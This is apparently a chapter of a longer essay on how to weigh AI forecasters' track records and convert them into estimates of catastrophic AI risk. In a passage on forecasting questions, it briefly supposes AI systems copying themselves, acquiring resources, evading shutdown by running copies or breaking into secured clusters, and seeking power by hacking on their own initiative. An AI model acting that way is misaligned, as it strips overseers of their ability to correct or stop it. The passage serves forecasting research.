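Experts in the tournament expected too little of AI, but those in an earlier survey erred in both directions. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 published AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), compared their median dates with what had happened since. By his count, six milestones came sooner than the researchers expected, and six came later or were overdue. They expected the essay in 2023,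 which is when he thinks AI managed it. Only one milestone, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the range of dates they had been 90 percent sure of. AI had not reached it by the end of that range.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with mostly different researchers, and this time their forecasts were very poor. By mid-2023, AI had reached nine milestones sooner than they expected and none later. It had reached three of the nine before the survey began, including winning at poker, which a program had done in 2019 but the researchers expected in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more within about three months, although the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

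The count of nine early milestones and no late ones overstates the bias, because the earliest median date in the second survey was 2024 and nothing on the list could have been late in 2023. The researchers' confidence is more damaging, because eight of the nine milestones came before the range of dates they had been 90 percent sure of.

Alexander suspects that the first survey's success was partly luck. Researchers may tend to put moderately hard tasks five or ten years away whenever someone asks. Their typical date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys. If machines happen to master the tasks in about 2022, this habit produces good forecasts in 2016 and very bad ones in 2022. The answers also depended on the wording. The median answer was 2061 when Grace asked when machines would be better and cheaper than people at every task, but 2138 when she asked about every occupation.

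*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a later survey in the series, warns that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting in general. It also cites a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they were asked. It argues that AI researchers are still worth consulting because they know the technology and have watched it develop.

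Events since 2023 have made the first survey look less balanced, at least in mathematics. The 2016 researchers expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, in 2051 and to prove theorems worthy of the best journals in 2066. The Putnam is a different contest from the Olympiad, but AI's gold medal at the Olympiad in 2025 makes 2051 look decades too late. At the start of 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave roughly a one-in-five chance that AI would write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal by the end of that year. But a fair recount would also have to include physical tasks such as laundry, which the researchers had expected AI to master by about 2021 and which it had not mastered two years later.

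Other forecasters have shown no consistent error in either direction. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, published an analysis on its website that pooled the AI questions from Metaculus tournaments. If the forecasts had been too slow, the results would have clustered at the fast end of the predicted ranges, but they were spread evenly enough that the analysis found no evidence of bias. Some groups of forecasters underestimated AI in some years, and looking only at the forecasts of 2022 would make this seem like a general rule.

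### The forecasts for 2025

In late 2024, AI Digest invited people to forecast what would happen in AI by the end of 2025, and 421 did. Most would count as advocates in this debate. Three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that machines able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. Half expected such machines by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

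| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

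(The revenue figure is December's revenue multiplied by 12.)

The forecasters have a respectable record. They were almost exactly right about two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They expected about three times as much public concern as pollsters found, and about half the revenue that the companies earned. The low revenue forecasts are evidence that advocates don't always exaggerate, since exaggerating revenue would have helped them. The forecasters were also overconfident about revenue. Some gave ranges that they were 80 percent sure contained the actual figure, but only 58 percent of those ranges did.

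Epoch AI also compared forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The second group scored slightly better on the benchmarks, but a gap that size would appear by chance about 39 percent of the time if the two groups were equally good. As in the tournament, beliefs about the long run barely mattered for accuracy over a year.

This doesn't test skeptics, though, because some 90 percent of all the forecasters expected human-level machines by 2040. The slower group consisted mostly of people who expected them only a little later than the rest. Benchmark forecasts may also fail to capture the disagreement. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario "AI 2027", and Mechanize co-founder Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is several decades away. They differ greatly about when it will arrive, partly because Erdil thinks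 benchmark scores are less informative about it, so both could predict next year's scores correctly and still disagree.

Cotra finished third of the 421, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting competitions, came 14th. When Cotra reviewed her own answers, she found that she had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She writes that she "completely bombed" the revenue question by predicting $17 billion. She suspects that the survey's 2024 starting figure of about $4.5 billion was too low; a friend of hers put it at about $6.4 billion. Applying the same growth rate to the higher figure would have given a prediction of about $24 billion, still well short of the actual revenue.

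### How "AI 2027" did in its first year

"AI 2027" contains enough dated numbers to grade. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that its quantitative measures, taken together, had advanced at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event predicted for a year after the scenario's publication in April 2025 would take about 18 and a half months to arrive. Critics who said in 2025 that the scenario's timeline was too fast were right about that year.

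The forecasters graded themselves, as Marcus did when he gave himself seven out of seven, but their grade is easier to believe because it was unfavorable. The average also hides large differences. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the people responsible for the grading noted that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario. "AI 2027" also described somewhat faster progress than the forecasters' median predictions, so when events lag the scenario, those predictions are off by less. Readers who give the forecasters credit for their slower medians shouldn't also give them credit for whatever the scenario gets right by being fast.

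The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written an earlier forecast in 2021 called "What 2026 Looks Like". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander, who helped write the new scenario, said that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then listed several exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. The rise in AI propaganda he expected didn't happen. Critics usually accuse him of expecting things too soon, but he expected the chip restrictions and the Diplomacy result too late.

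Kokotajlo's forecast still looks impressive, and its misses are public. But readers heard about it in 2025 because it had done well. If 50 people had written similar posts in 2021, the best post would probably look prophetic, and hardly anyone would reread the other 49.

### "The AI people have been right a lot"

The journalist Dylan Matthews made the broadest recent case for trusting advocates. In a 2015 Vox article, he complained that speculation about AI was distracting effective altruists from global poverty. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) calls that complaint a mistake and says he now has much more trust in the people he criticized. He admits that they disagree among themselves and that trusting them is a blunt rule. He doesn't adopt their estimates. He is still extremely skeptical of predictions of 30 percent annual economic growth, but he no longer dismisses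 them outright.

Matthews has a point about 2015. The people he met at a conference that year thought AI might soon matter enormously, and several built careers on that belief. Chris Olah later co-founded Anthropic, and Amanda Askell shaped the personality of its chatbot, Claude. Matthews had assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream scientists and financial institutions would already be preparing for it. They weren't, and he now thinks less of their foresight. Both he and his critics can accept that AI became important, so it is fair to count the prediction as correct, although "AI could be a huge deal" is much vaguer than a prediction of a benchmark score.

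Matthews's list of people is harder to defend as evidence about a whole community, because the attendees whose names he remembers are the ones who became prominent. For recent accuracy he cites Cotra and Wildeford, whose forecasts for 2025 he calls very accurate. Both finished in the top 14 of the 421 people in that survey. If everyone had been equally skilled, two people named beforehand would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of both finishing that high. But somebody always finishes in the top 14, and a writer can pick names after seeing the results. Matthews wasn't doing only that, since Wildeford already had a reputation as a forecaster. Still, nearly everyone they beat was also worried about AI, so their ranking shows that they forecast better than most other advocates but gives no information about skeptics.

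Cotra's longer record is mixed as well. In 2020 she published a model that gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2052. Two years later, she moved the date to 2040. Nobody can grade either date yet, but a 12-year shift within two years is relevant to how much confidence her next estimate deserves.

Matthews's other example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 report *Situational Awareness* predicted human-level AI by 2027. Matthews says most of the report's predictions have turned out right, and notes that it forecast $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026, when the actual figure was heading for $650 billion or more. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) is stricter. Of eight major predictions, it lists three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong one was that freely available models would fade. Three out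 of four is good, but the predictions listed as on track haven't yet been proven correct, and the best-known prediction, human-level AI by 2027, could still fail.

Matthews now works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which employed Cotra when she built her model. He discloses this, and admitting he was wrong hurt his pride somewhat. But he has a stake in the answer, as Mechanize's founders do.

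### People who expected too much

The best-known recent miss in the other direction is Musk's guess that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of graded forecasts, rates it "mostly false" and adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Others on the list were easier to grade. Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These are a handful of famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. None of the models solved one, which gave his forecast a Brier score of 0.36. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have artificial general intelligence by the end of the year. He was wrong, but he had defined the term precisely, as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof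 assistant as well as he could.

These forecasts failed for the opposite reason to Zitron's and count as misses under the same rule, but they are harder to assign to a side. Musk sells AI and has also warned that it could end humanity, so his miss counts against him but fits neither "optimists" nor "advocates" very well. Anthropic is also hard to place, because it has predicted powerful AI by early 2027 and has warned for years about the dangers. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of that at about 6 percent. Redwood works on keeping AI under control, so in this case people who take the risk seriously doubt an aggressive date. If early 2027 passes without such a system, a critic who blames "the doomers" for the failed forecast would be overlooking Redwood's published doubts.

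Experts overall still seem to be making the opposite mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists and others. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Most of these forecasts are still open, so this judgment is weaker evidence than the tournament's resolved questions.

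Superforecasters no longer always expect slower AI progress than other groups do. The panel also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy that uses a group of superforecasters from 2024 as its standard. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute thought the best AI systems had probably drawn level, though it cautioned in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the ranges of error overlap and that later results could change this conclusion.

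Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* objects to how the institute compares people with machines and reports that AI has not equaled superforecasters in the company's client work, though it concedes that the sample is small. It also points out that professional forecasters still beat AI by a large margin in Metaculus's quarterly contests. Good Judgment would lose business if the institute were right, but the Metaculus results don't rely on Good Judgment's own reporting. The institute plans to collect new superforecaster answers in the fall of 2026, which should make the comparison fairer.

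The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent, so a yes would favor the experts by 9 to 1. A no would favor the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (99 percent to 91 percent), because both groups expect it.

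The Forecasting Research Institute also let the two sides choose questions together. Of the 22 participants, some put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the rest put it at 0.12 percent. They looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would most change their minds, and expected even good ones to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups' estimates.

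## Working out the discount for a judgment about risk

After grading someone's predictions fairly, a reader still has to decide how far to adjust that person's estimate of AI risk because of the failed ones. The failures may justify a large adjustment or almost none, and sometimes they justify one in the opposite direction from what the critic intended.

### Did the risk estimate depend on the prediction?

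A failed prediction matters most when the person who made it relied on it in their argument about risk. The failure then weakens that argument, no matter who repeats it. Otherwise, the failure only gives readers a reason to trust the person somewhat less.

Yudkowsky's failed prediction that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 bears only on his reliability, because his current case for AI risk doesn't depend on it. His expectation that AI would improve very suddenly matters more. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel calls a sudden takeoff arguably the central premise of the early arguments for AI risk. Those arguments often started from the claim that takeoff would be fast, which would give an AI the opportunity to overpower everyone else. If progress stays gradual, they lose that premise, even for readers who think highly of Yudkowsky. Garfinkel grants that a strong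 case might not need a sudden takeoff. But anyone who makes such a case has to defend it on its own merits, without relying on the confidence people had in the old one.

The same test applies to skeptics. Someone who says AI is safe because language models are about to stop improving loses that reason if the models keep improving. Continued progress doesn't weaken the argument of Mechanize's founders, because they never expected the models to stop improving.

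People are tempted to treat an opponent's failed prediction as a premise of their view on risk and an ally's as a passing remark. One check is to ask what the person would have said if the prediction had come true. A skeptic who would have cited a stall in 2022 as a reason not to worry can't dismiss the progress since then as irrelevant. Likewise, an advocate who would have cited the arrival of AGI in 2025 as a reason for alarm has to accept that its absence is relevant.

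### Splitting the estimate in two

The estimated risk from AI by a certain date is the chance that highly capable AI will arrive by then (the arrival estimate) multiplied by the chance that it will cause a catastrophe if it does arrive (the danger estimate). This leaves out any catastrophe that weaker AI might cause.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skeptic gives highly capable AI a 10 percent chance of arriving and a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The skeptic's overall risk estimate is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent. An advocate who puts those chances at 90 percent and 50 percent has an overall estimate of 45 percent, which is 90 times as high.

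Nearly all the predictions that anyone can grade today are about what AI will be able to do and when. Suppose a reader, based on both people's records, replaces both arrival estimates with 60 percent. The skeptic's risk estimate then rises sixfold to 3 percent, and the advocate's falls by a third to 30 percent. The two risk estimates now differ by a factor of 10 instead of 90.

The rest of the gap comes from the danger estimates, 5 percent and 50 percent, and neither person has a resolved record on that question. A critic who raises the 5 percent because of the skeptic's failed predictions about language models, or lowers the 50 percent because of the advocate's missed dates for AGI, needs evidence that a general fault, such as overconfidence, affects both kinds of estimate. In the 2022 tournament, though, accuracy on resolved questions was almost unrelated to people's long-run estimates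 of risk.

### What 22 forecasters disagreed about

The arrival estimates may account for even less of the disagreement among people who have studied the subject closely. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 skeptical and 11 concerned forecasters, the 22 participants mentioned at the end of the previous section, to find out why the two groups' estimates were so far apart. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

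The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the 2022 tournament and had explained their reasons well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them. Several of the concerned participants had strong public records on short-range forecasts, so the study didn't simply set good forecasters against worried experts.

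Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for events that might change their minds. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited government and public reactions to AI that spring.

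The median skeptic gave powerful AI a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88 percent. Dividing each group's final risk estimate by its arrival estimate gives the danger if powerful AI arrives, which is about 0.13 percent for the skeptics and 23 percent for the concerned group. This is rough, because the medians may come from different people, but it suggests that agreeing on the chance of arrival would have barely narrowed the gap.

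But part of the disagreement was still about capability. Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds people's cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. Some skeptics thought that many important tasks would still need people after AI reached that level, and that robots would take longer to develop. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the skeptics 2450. So whether a disagreement counts as one about danger depends partly on how capable AI must be to count as having arrived. A skeptic's record on capability is still relevant to the 2450 date, even if it no longer matters to the 90 percent figure.

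Faster progress doesn't necessarily mean more danger, either. The researchers asked what participants would conclude if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070. Ten would raise their estimate of the risk, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought AI that useful would also be dangerous. So a skeptic who turns out to be wrong about growth may not have underestimated the risk.

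### Which events would change their minds

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for informative questions. They turned the best into 33 questions to forecast in about ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. For each question, participants gave the chance of a yes and their risk estimate if the answer was yes. The researchers then worked out what the estimate should be after a no. For example, one concerned participant put the risk at 30 percent and gave a 20 percent chance to an event that would lower it to 15 percent. To be consistent, that participant had to raise the estimate to about 33.8 percent if the event didn't happen, because 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 33.8 is about 30.

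The table shows the two questions due by 2030 that each group would learn the most from, and one that mattered to both. METR is an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

| Question | Group | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates? | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.4% |
| Will two major powers be formally at war for at least a year? | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% |
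| Will the median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | Skeptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Will superforecasters be over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100? | Skeptics | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| Will METR or a similar group find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
| The same METR question | Skeptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |

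(Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row don't describe any one person.)

Each group would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. The median skeptic wouldn't move at all if safety researchers became less worried. One skeptic explained that those researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they changed their minds, that might not be a reason to do the same. The concerned group would give some weight to superforecasters, but much less than to safety researchers.

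Participants would learn little even from the answers to these questions. Rosenberg and colleagues compared the value of each answer with the value of knowing for certain whether AI would cause the catastrophe. The answer to the best question was worth about 2.4 percent as much as certainty to the median concerned participant and 1.2 percent as much to the median skeptic. When each person used their own best question, the figures rose to about 5 and 10 percent. Common topics of debate, such as whether American economic growth would average 4 percent up to 2030, were worth nothing to the median member of either group.

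The METR question narrowed the gap between the groups more than any other question, but only by about 5 percent for a typical pair. In that pair, the skeptic's estimate was 0.2 percent and the concerned participant's was 22.9 percent. If the answer were yes, their disagreement would widen to about 30 percentage points, because the concerned participant would become more worried while the skeptic would hardly change. If the answer were no, which both thought more likely, the disagreement would narrow to about 19 points.

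Very low estimates also limit how much people can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance of later raising it to 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent risk already amounts to 0.1 percent.

The METR question is more useful for judging track records than it looks. The concerned group's median probability of a yes was 25% and the skeptics' was 1%, so a yes would favor the concerned group by 25 to 1. A no would favor the skeptics by only 99 to 75, or about 1.3 to 1. Either answer would be evidence about which group forecasts AI's abilities better, but the groups might still disagree about danger.

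Most of the questions run until 2030, so they can't resolve no before then. They could resolve yes earlier, but the wording is ambiguous enough that it is unclear whether any already has. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked what evading shutdown means in the METR question. It could mean running several copies so that the others replace any that someone switches off, or breaking into secured private computing clusters, which would be much harder. Another question, which is easier to satisfy, is whether developers will try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems after it seeks power. The system must have cost at least $10 million, but a single act of hacking on its own initiative would count as seeking power. The concerned group gave this a 30 percent chance and the skeptics 5 percent, and they could easily disagree about whether an incident during a safety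 test counts.

The participants' stated reactions may not be reliable. One question was about AI killing people in two incidents, the second deadlier than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk to 37 percent. When the researchers asked for an hour's thought, the answer was 17 percent, below the group's starting estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in a forecast for 2100.

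### Correcting an error or trusting the person less

A thermometer that always reads three degrees low is as useful as an accurate one to anyone who knows to add three degrees. Readers can correct a forecaster's judgments in much the same way if the errors consistently run in one direction. If the errors run in both directions, readers can't know which way to correct a particular judgment, so it makes sense to give it less weight than the judgments of better forecasters.

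The choice between giving a forecaster less weight and correcting for their usual error matters because the two can move an estimate in opposite directions. Suppose a skeptic gives AI a 30 percent chance of reaching some ability by 2030, and the reader would otherwise estimate 20 percent. The skeptic's earlier forecasts all predicted slower progress than occurred. Giving the skeptic less weight would lower the estimate from 30 percent toward 20, but correcting for the skeptic's usual error would raise it above 30.

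Correcting for a person's tendency to err in one direction needs more evidence, however. Someone who is equally likely to predict progress that is too fast or too slow has a 1 in 16 chance of making five independent errors in the same direction. If the errors all come from underestimating the same few language models, they aren't independent, so they are weaker evidence of a lasting tendency. The person may also have already made the correction. Cotra moved her date for human-level AI from 2052 to 2040, so moving the 2040 date earlier because 2052 looked too late would count one error twice.

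An overconfident person gives probabilities too close to 0 or 100 percent, so a reader should move them toward the middle. If events that someone called 90 percent likely have happened 60 percent of the time, the reader should treat that person's next 90 percent forecast on a similar question as about 60 percent.

Richard Ngo wanted to treat Yudkowsky roughly this way. He argued about it with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, in the comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Both men, who are among the five researchers in the table's first question, thought Yudkowsky was overconfident. Ngo preferred correcting for this to giving Yudkowsky less weight than more cautious, better-calibrated people, which was how he described Garfinkel's advice. Shah noted that this description wasn't quite accurate. Garfinkel had asked only that Yudkowsky get no more weight than other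 smart people who had spent a lot of time thinking about AI risk. Ngo thought coherent worldviews were rare, and that taking answers from different people question by question loses the connections between those answers. Shah pointed out that readers could also give considerable weight to Yudkowsky's worldview as it stands, and said he would be inclined to do that himself if he lacked expertise in AI and had to defer to someone.

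Ngo and Shah also disagreed about whether exact probabilities matter. Ngo said that halving Yudkowsky's probability from 90 to 45 percent would rarely change a decision about funding AI safety, because other uncertainties are larger than a factor of two. Shah replied that this view was "overly research-centric" and that people who have to make decisions now need the numbers. He gave the example of money spent on preventing extinction from engineered diseases. If AI is 99.99 percent certain to kill everyone, a figure he had heard secondhand as Yudkowsky's, that spending matters in only one in 10,000 possible futures, compared with more than half if the chance is below 50 percent.

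Ngo answered that readers should work out what each worldview recommends and then find a compromise, instead of combining probabilities. Shah restated this as giving each person a weight and dividing money and time accordingly, and Ngo largely agreed. But Shah pointed out that the weights still matter a great deal, since cutting one person's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 redirects a fifth of the resources.

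Ngo is right when the probabilities are moderate, but Shah is right when they are extreme. Lowering a risk estimate from 90 to 45 percent halves it, while lowering one from 99.99 to 50 percent makes the estimated chance of survival 5,000 times as high. The same is true of extremely low estimates. By the end of the study, the skeptics' estimates ranged from 0.0001 percent to 2 percent, a 20,000-fold difference. Correcting the lowest for overconfidence could change whether spending on AI safety looks worthwhile. Readers who keep Yudkowsky's ideas but discount his certainty should do the same for LeCun, whose confident prediction about the table failed but whose doubts about learning from text alone may still have some merit.

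### How the baseline affects the result

Giving someone's estimate less weight means moving it toward a baseline. Suppose the baseline is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, an advocate says 50 percent and a skeptic says 1 percent. If their track records justify giving each estimate half weight, the advocate's becomes 27.5 percent (the average of 50 and 5) and the skeptic's becomes 3 percent.

The same discount lowers the advocate's estimate by 22.5 percentage points and raises the skeptic's by two, which makes it look much harsher on the advocate. Proportionally, however, it cuts the advocate's estimate by a little less than half and triples the skeptic's, so people on either side can pick the comparison that makes them look worse treated.

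The result also depends on the method of averaging. Instead of averaging the probabilities, a reader can average the logarithms of their odds, which is the same as multiplying the two odds together and taking the square root. A 50 percent chance means odds of 1 to 1, and a 5 percent chance means odds of 1 to 19. The square root of 19 is about 4.4, so the combined odds are 1 to 4.4, or about 18.7 percent. The skeptic's estimate becomes about 2.3 percent. This method gives more weight to differences between small probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithms in their measures because they think a change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 percent.

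The table repeats the calculation with other baselines, always giving the advocate's 50 percent and the skeptic's 1 percent half weight.

| Baseline | Advocate, plain average | Skeptic, plain average | Advocate, log-odds | Skeptic, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.5% | 1% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 5% | 27.5% | 3% | 18.7% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 35% | 10.5% | 33.3% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 25.5% | 50% | 9.1% |

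Taking the plain average of the skeptic's 1 percent estimate and a 20 percent baseline raises the estimate more than tenfold. If the baseline is also 1 percent, no discount changes the skeptic's estimate. A 50 percent baseline does the same for an advocate whose estimate is 50 percent. So someone can collect and grade predictions fairly, apply identical discounts, and still favor one side by choosing that side's view as the baseline.

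Correcting for overconfidence can do this by accident. Halving the log-odds of every estimate pulls everyone toward 50 percent, which few people would choose as their baseline for human extinction. This gives exactly the results in the last row of the table, even though the method sounds neutral.

The baselines a reader might use also differ widely. A reader who gives the skeptic's 1 percent half weight in a plain average with the baseline would get 2 percent if the baseline were the 3 percent from the 2022 tournament's experts, and 0.69 percent if it were the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. The second result is below the skeptic's own estimate, so trusting the skeptic less would make the reader less worried. Garfinkel suggests using the average view of smart people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk, but he warns that this group may overestimate the risk, perhaps because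 worried people are more likely to study the subject.

History doesn't provide a neutral baseline for the risk of extinction. Humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, which suggests a very low baseline. But humans often drove large mammals to extinction when they arrived in new regions, which suggests a much higher one if AI becomes far more capable than people. Choosing between these comparisons means taking a position on the question the reader wants to settle. The fairest approach is to choose a baseline before looking at anyone's record, apply it to both sides, and also show the result under at least one other baseline that opponents would accept.

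### Do skeptics need a record at all?

Some skeptics would say they don't need a good track record because they aren't claiming anything extraordinary. On this view, advocates carry the burden of proof because they say AI may kill everyone, and people who are unconvinced can wait for better evidence.

A low starting probability is a good reason to demand strong evidence. If a reader starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, raising it to 10 percent takes evidence about 111 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't. But the low starting probability already includes the burden of proof, so using that burden again to excuse skeptics from scrutiny would count it twice.

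What the skeptic says also matters. Someone who says only "I haven't seen a convincing argument" has made no forecast, and readers can judge that remark by looking at the arguments. But a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent is claiming to know that the evidence is weak and that very little could be missing from it. If the same person was similarly sure that language models would never do things they soon did, readers have reason to doubt their certainty about the risk.

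The two groups in the study agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for so long, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside something much smarter than themselves.

One concerned participant noticed that where people placed the burden of proof affected how they did the arithmetic. Skeptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants tended to list the things that must go right for it to survive. With four steps at 50 percent each, the skeptics' method gives about a 6 percent chance of extinction, and the concerned group's gives about 94 percent. Saying that the other side has the burden of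 proof doesn't show which list is right.

### Whom to trust when everyone has been wrong

A reader who discounts both skeptics and advocates can still form an estimate, because a discount is rarely a complete dismissal. If an advocate puts the risk at 50 percent and a skeptic puts it at 1 percent, a reader who weights them equally gets a combined estimate of 25.5 percent. If the reader halves both weights and relies on no one else, the estimate stays the same because the two still count equally. If the reader gives the remaining half of the weight to a 5 percent baseline, the estimate falls to about 15 percent.

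The objection is stronger against the baseline, which usually comes from other people with imperfect records. The experts and superforecasters in the tournament both underestimated AI progress, for example. Readers can correct the arrival part of a baseline by comparing it with what AI has done since, without finding another group to trust. They can't check the danger part this way, so they should treat that estimate as uncertain whoever it came from.

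### Judging the argument instead

A more basic objection is that an argument is sound or unsound no matter who makes it, so readers should ignore track records. This is good advice for anyone able to follow the argument to the end. Garfinkel encourages people to read Yudkowsky's arguments and notes that Yudkowsky has spent a great deal of time setting them out for others to evaluate. But he thinks both arguments and track records deserve discussion, because non-experts form their views partly by considering arguments and partly by deferring to others.

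The study suggests that discussing arguments often isn't enough to bring estimates together. After weeks of reading and debate, participants in both groups could summarize the other side's case much as that side would have, but the groups' median estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150. The arguments gave reasons to expect more or less danger but no method for turning those reasons into a number, so each person had to rely on their own judgment.

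If readers find a mistake in an argument, they can reject it without knowing anything about its author, and a bad track record doesn't refute an argument they have checked and found sound. The author's record becomes useful when readers can't check a step, or when they have followed every step and still have to decide whether the chance of catastrophe is closer to 5 percent or 50.
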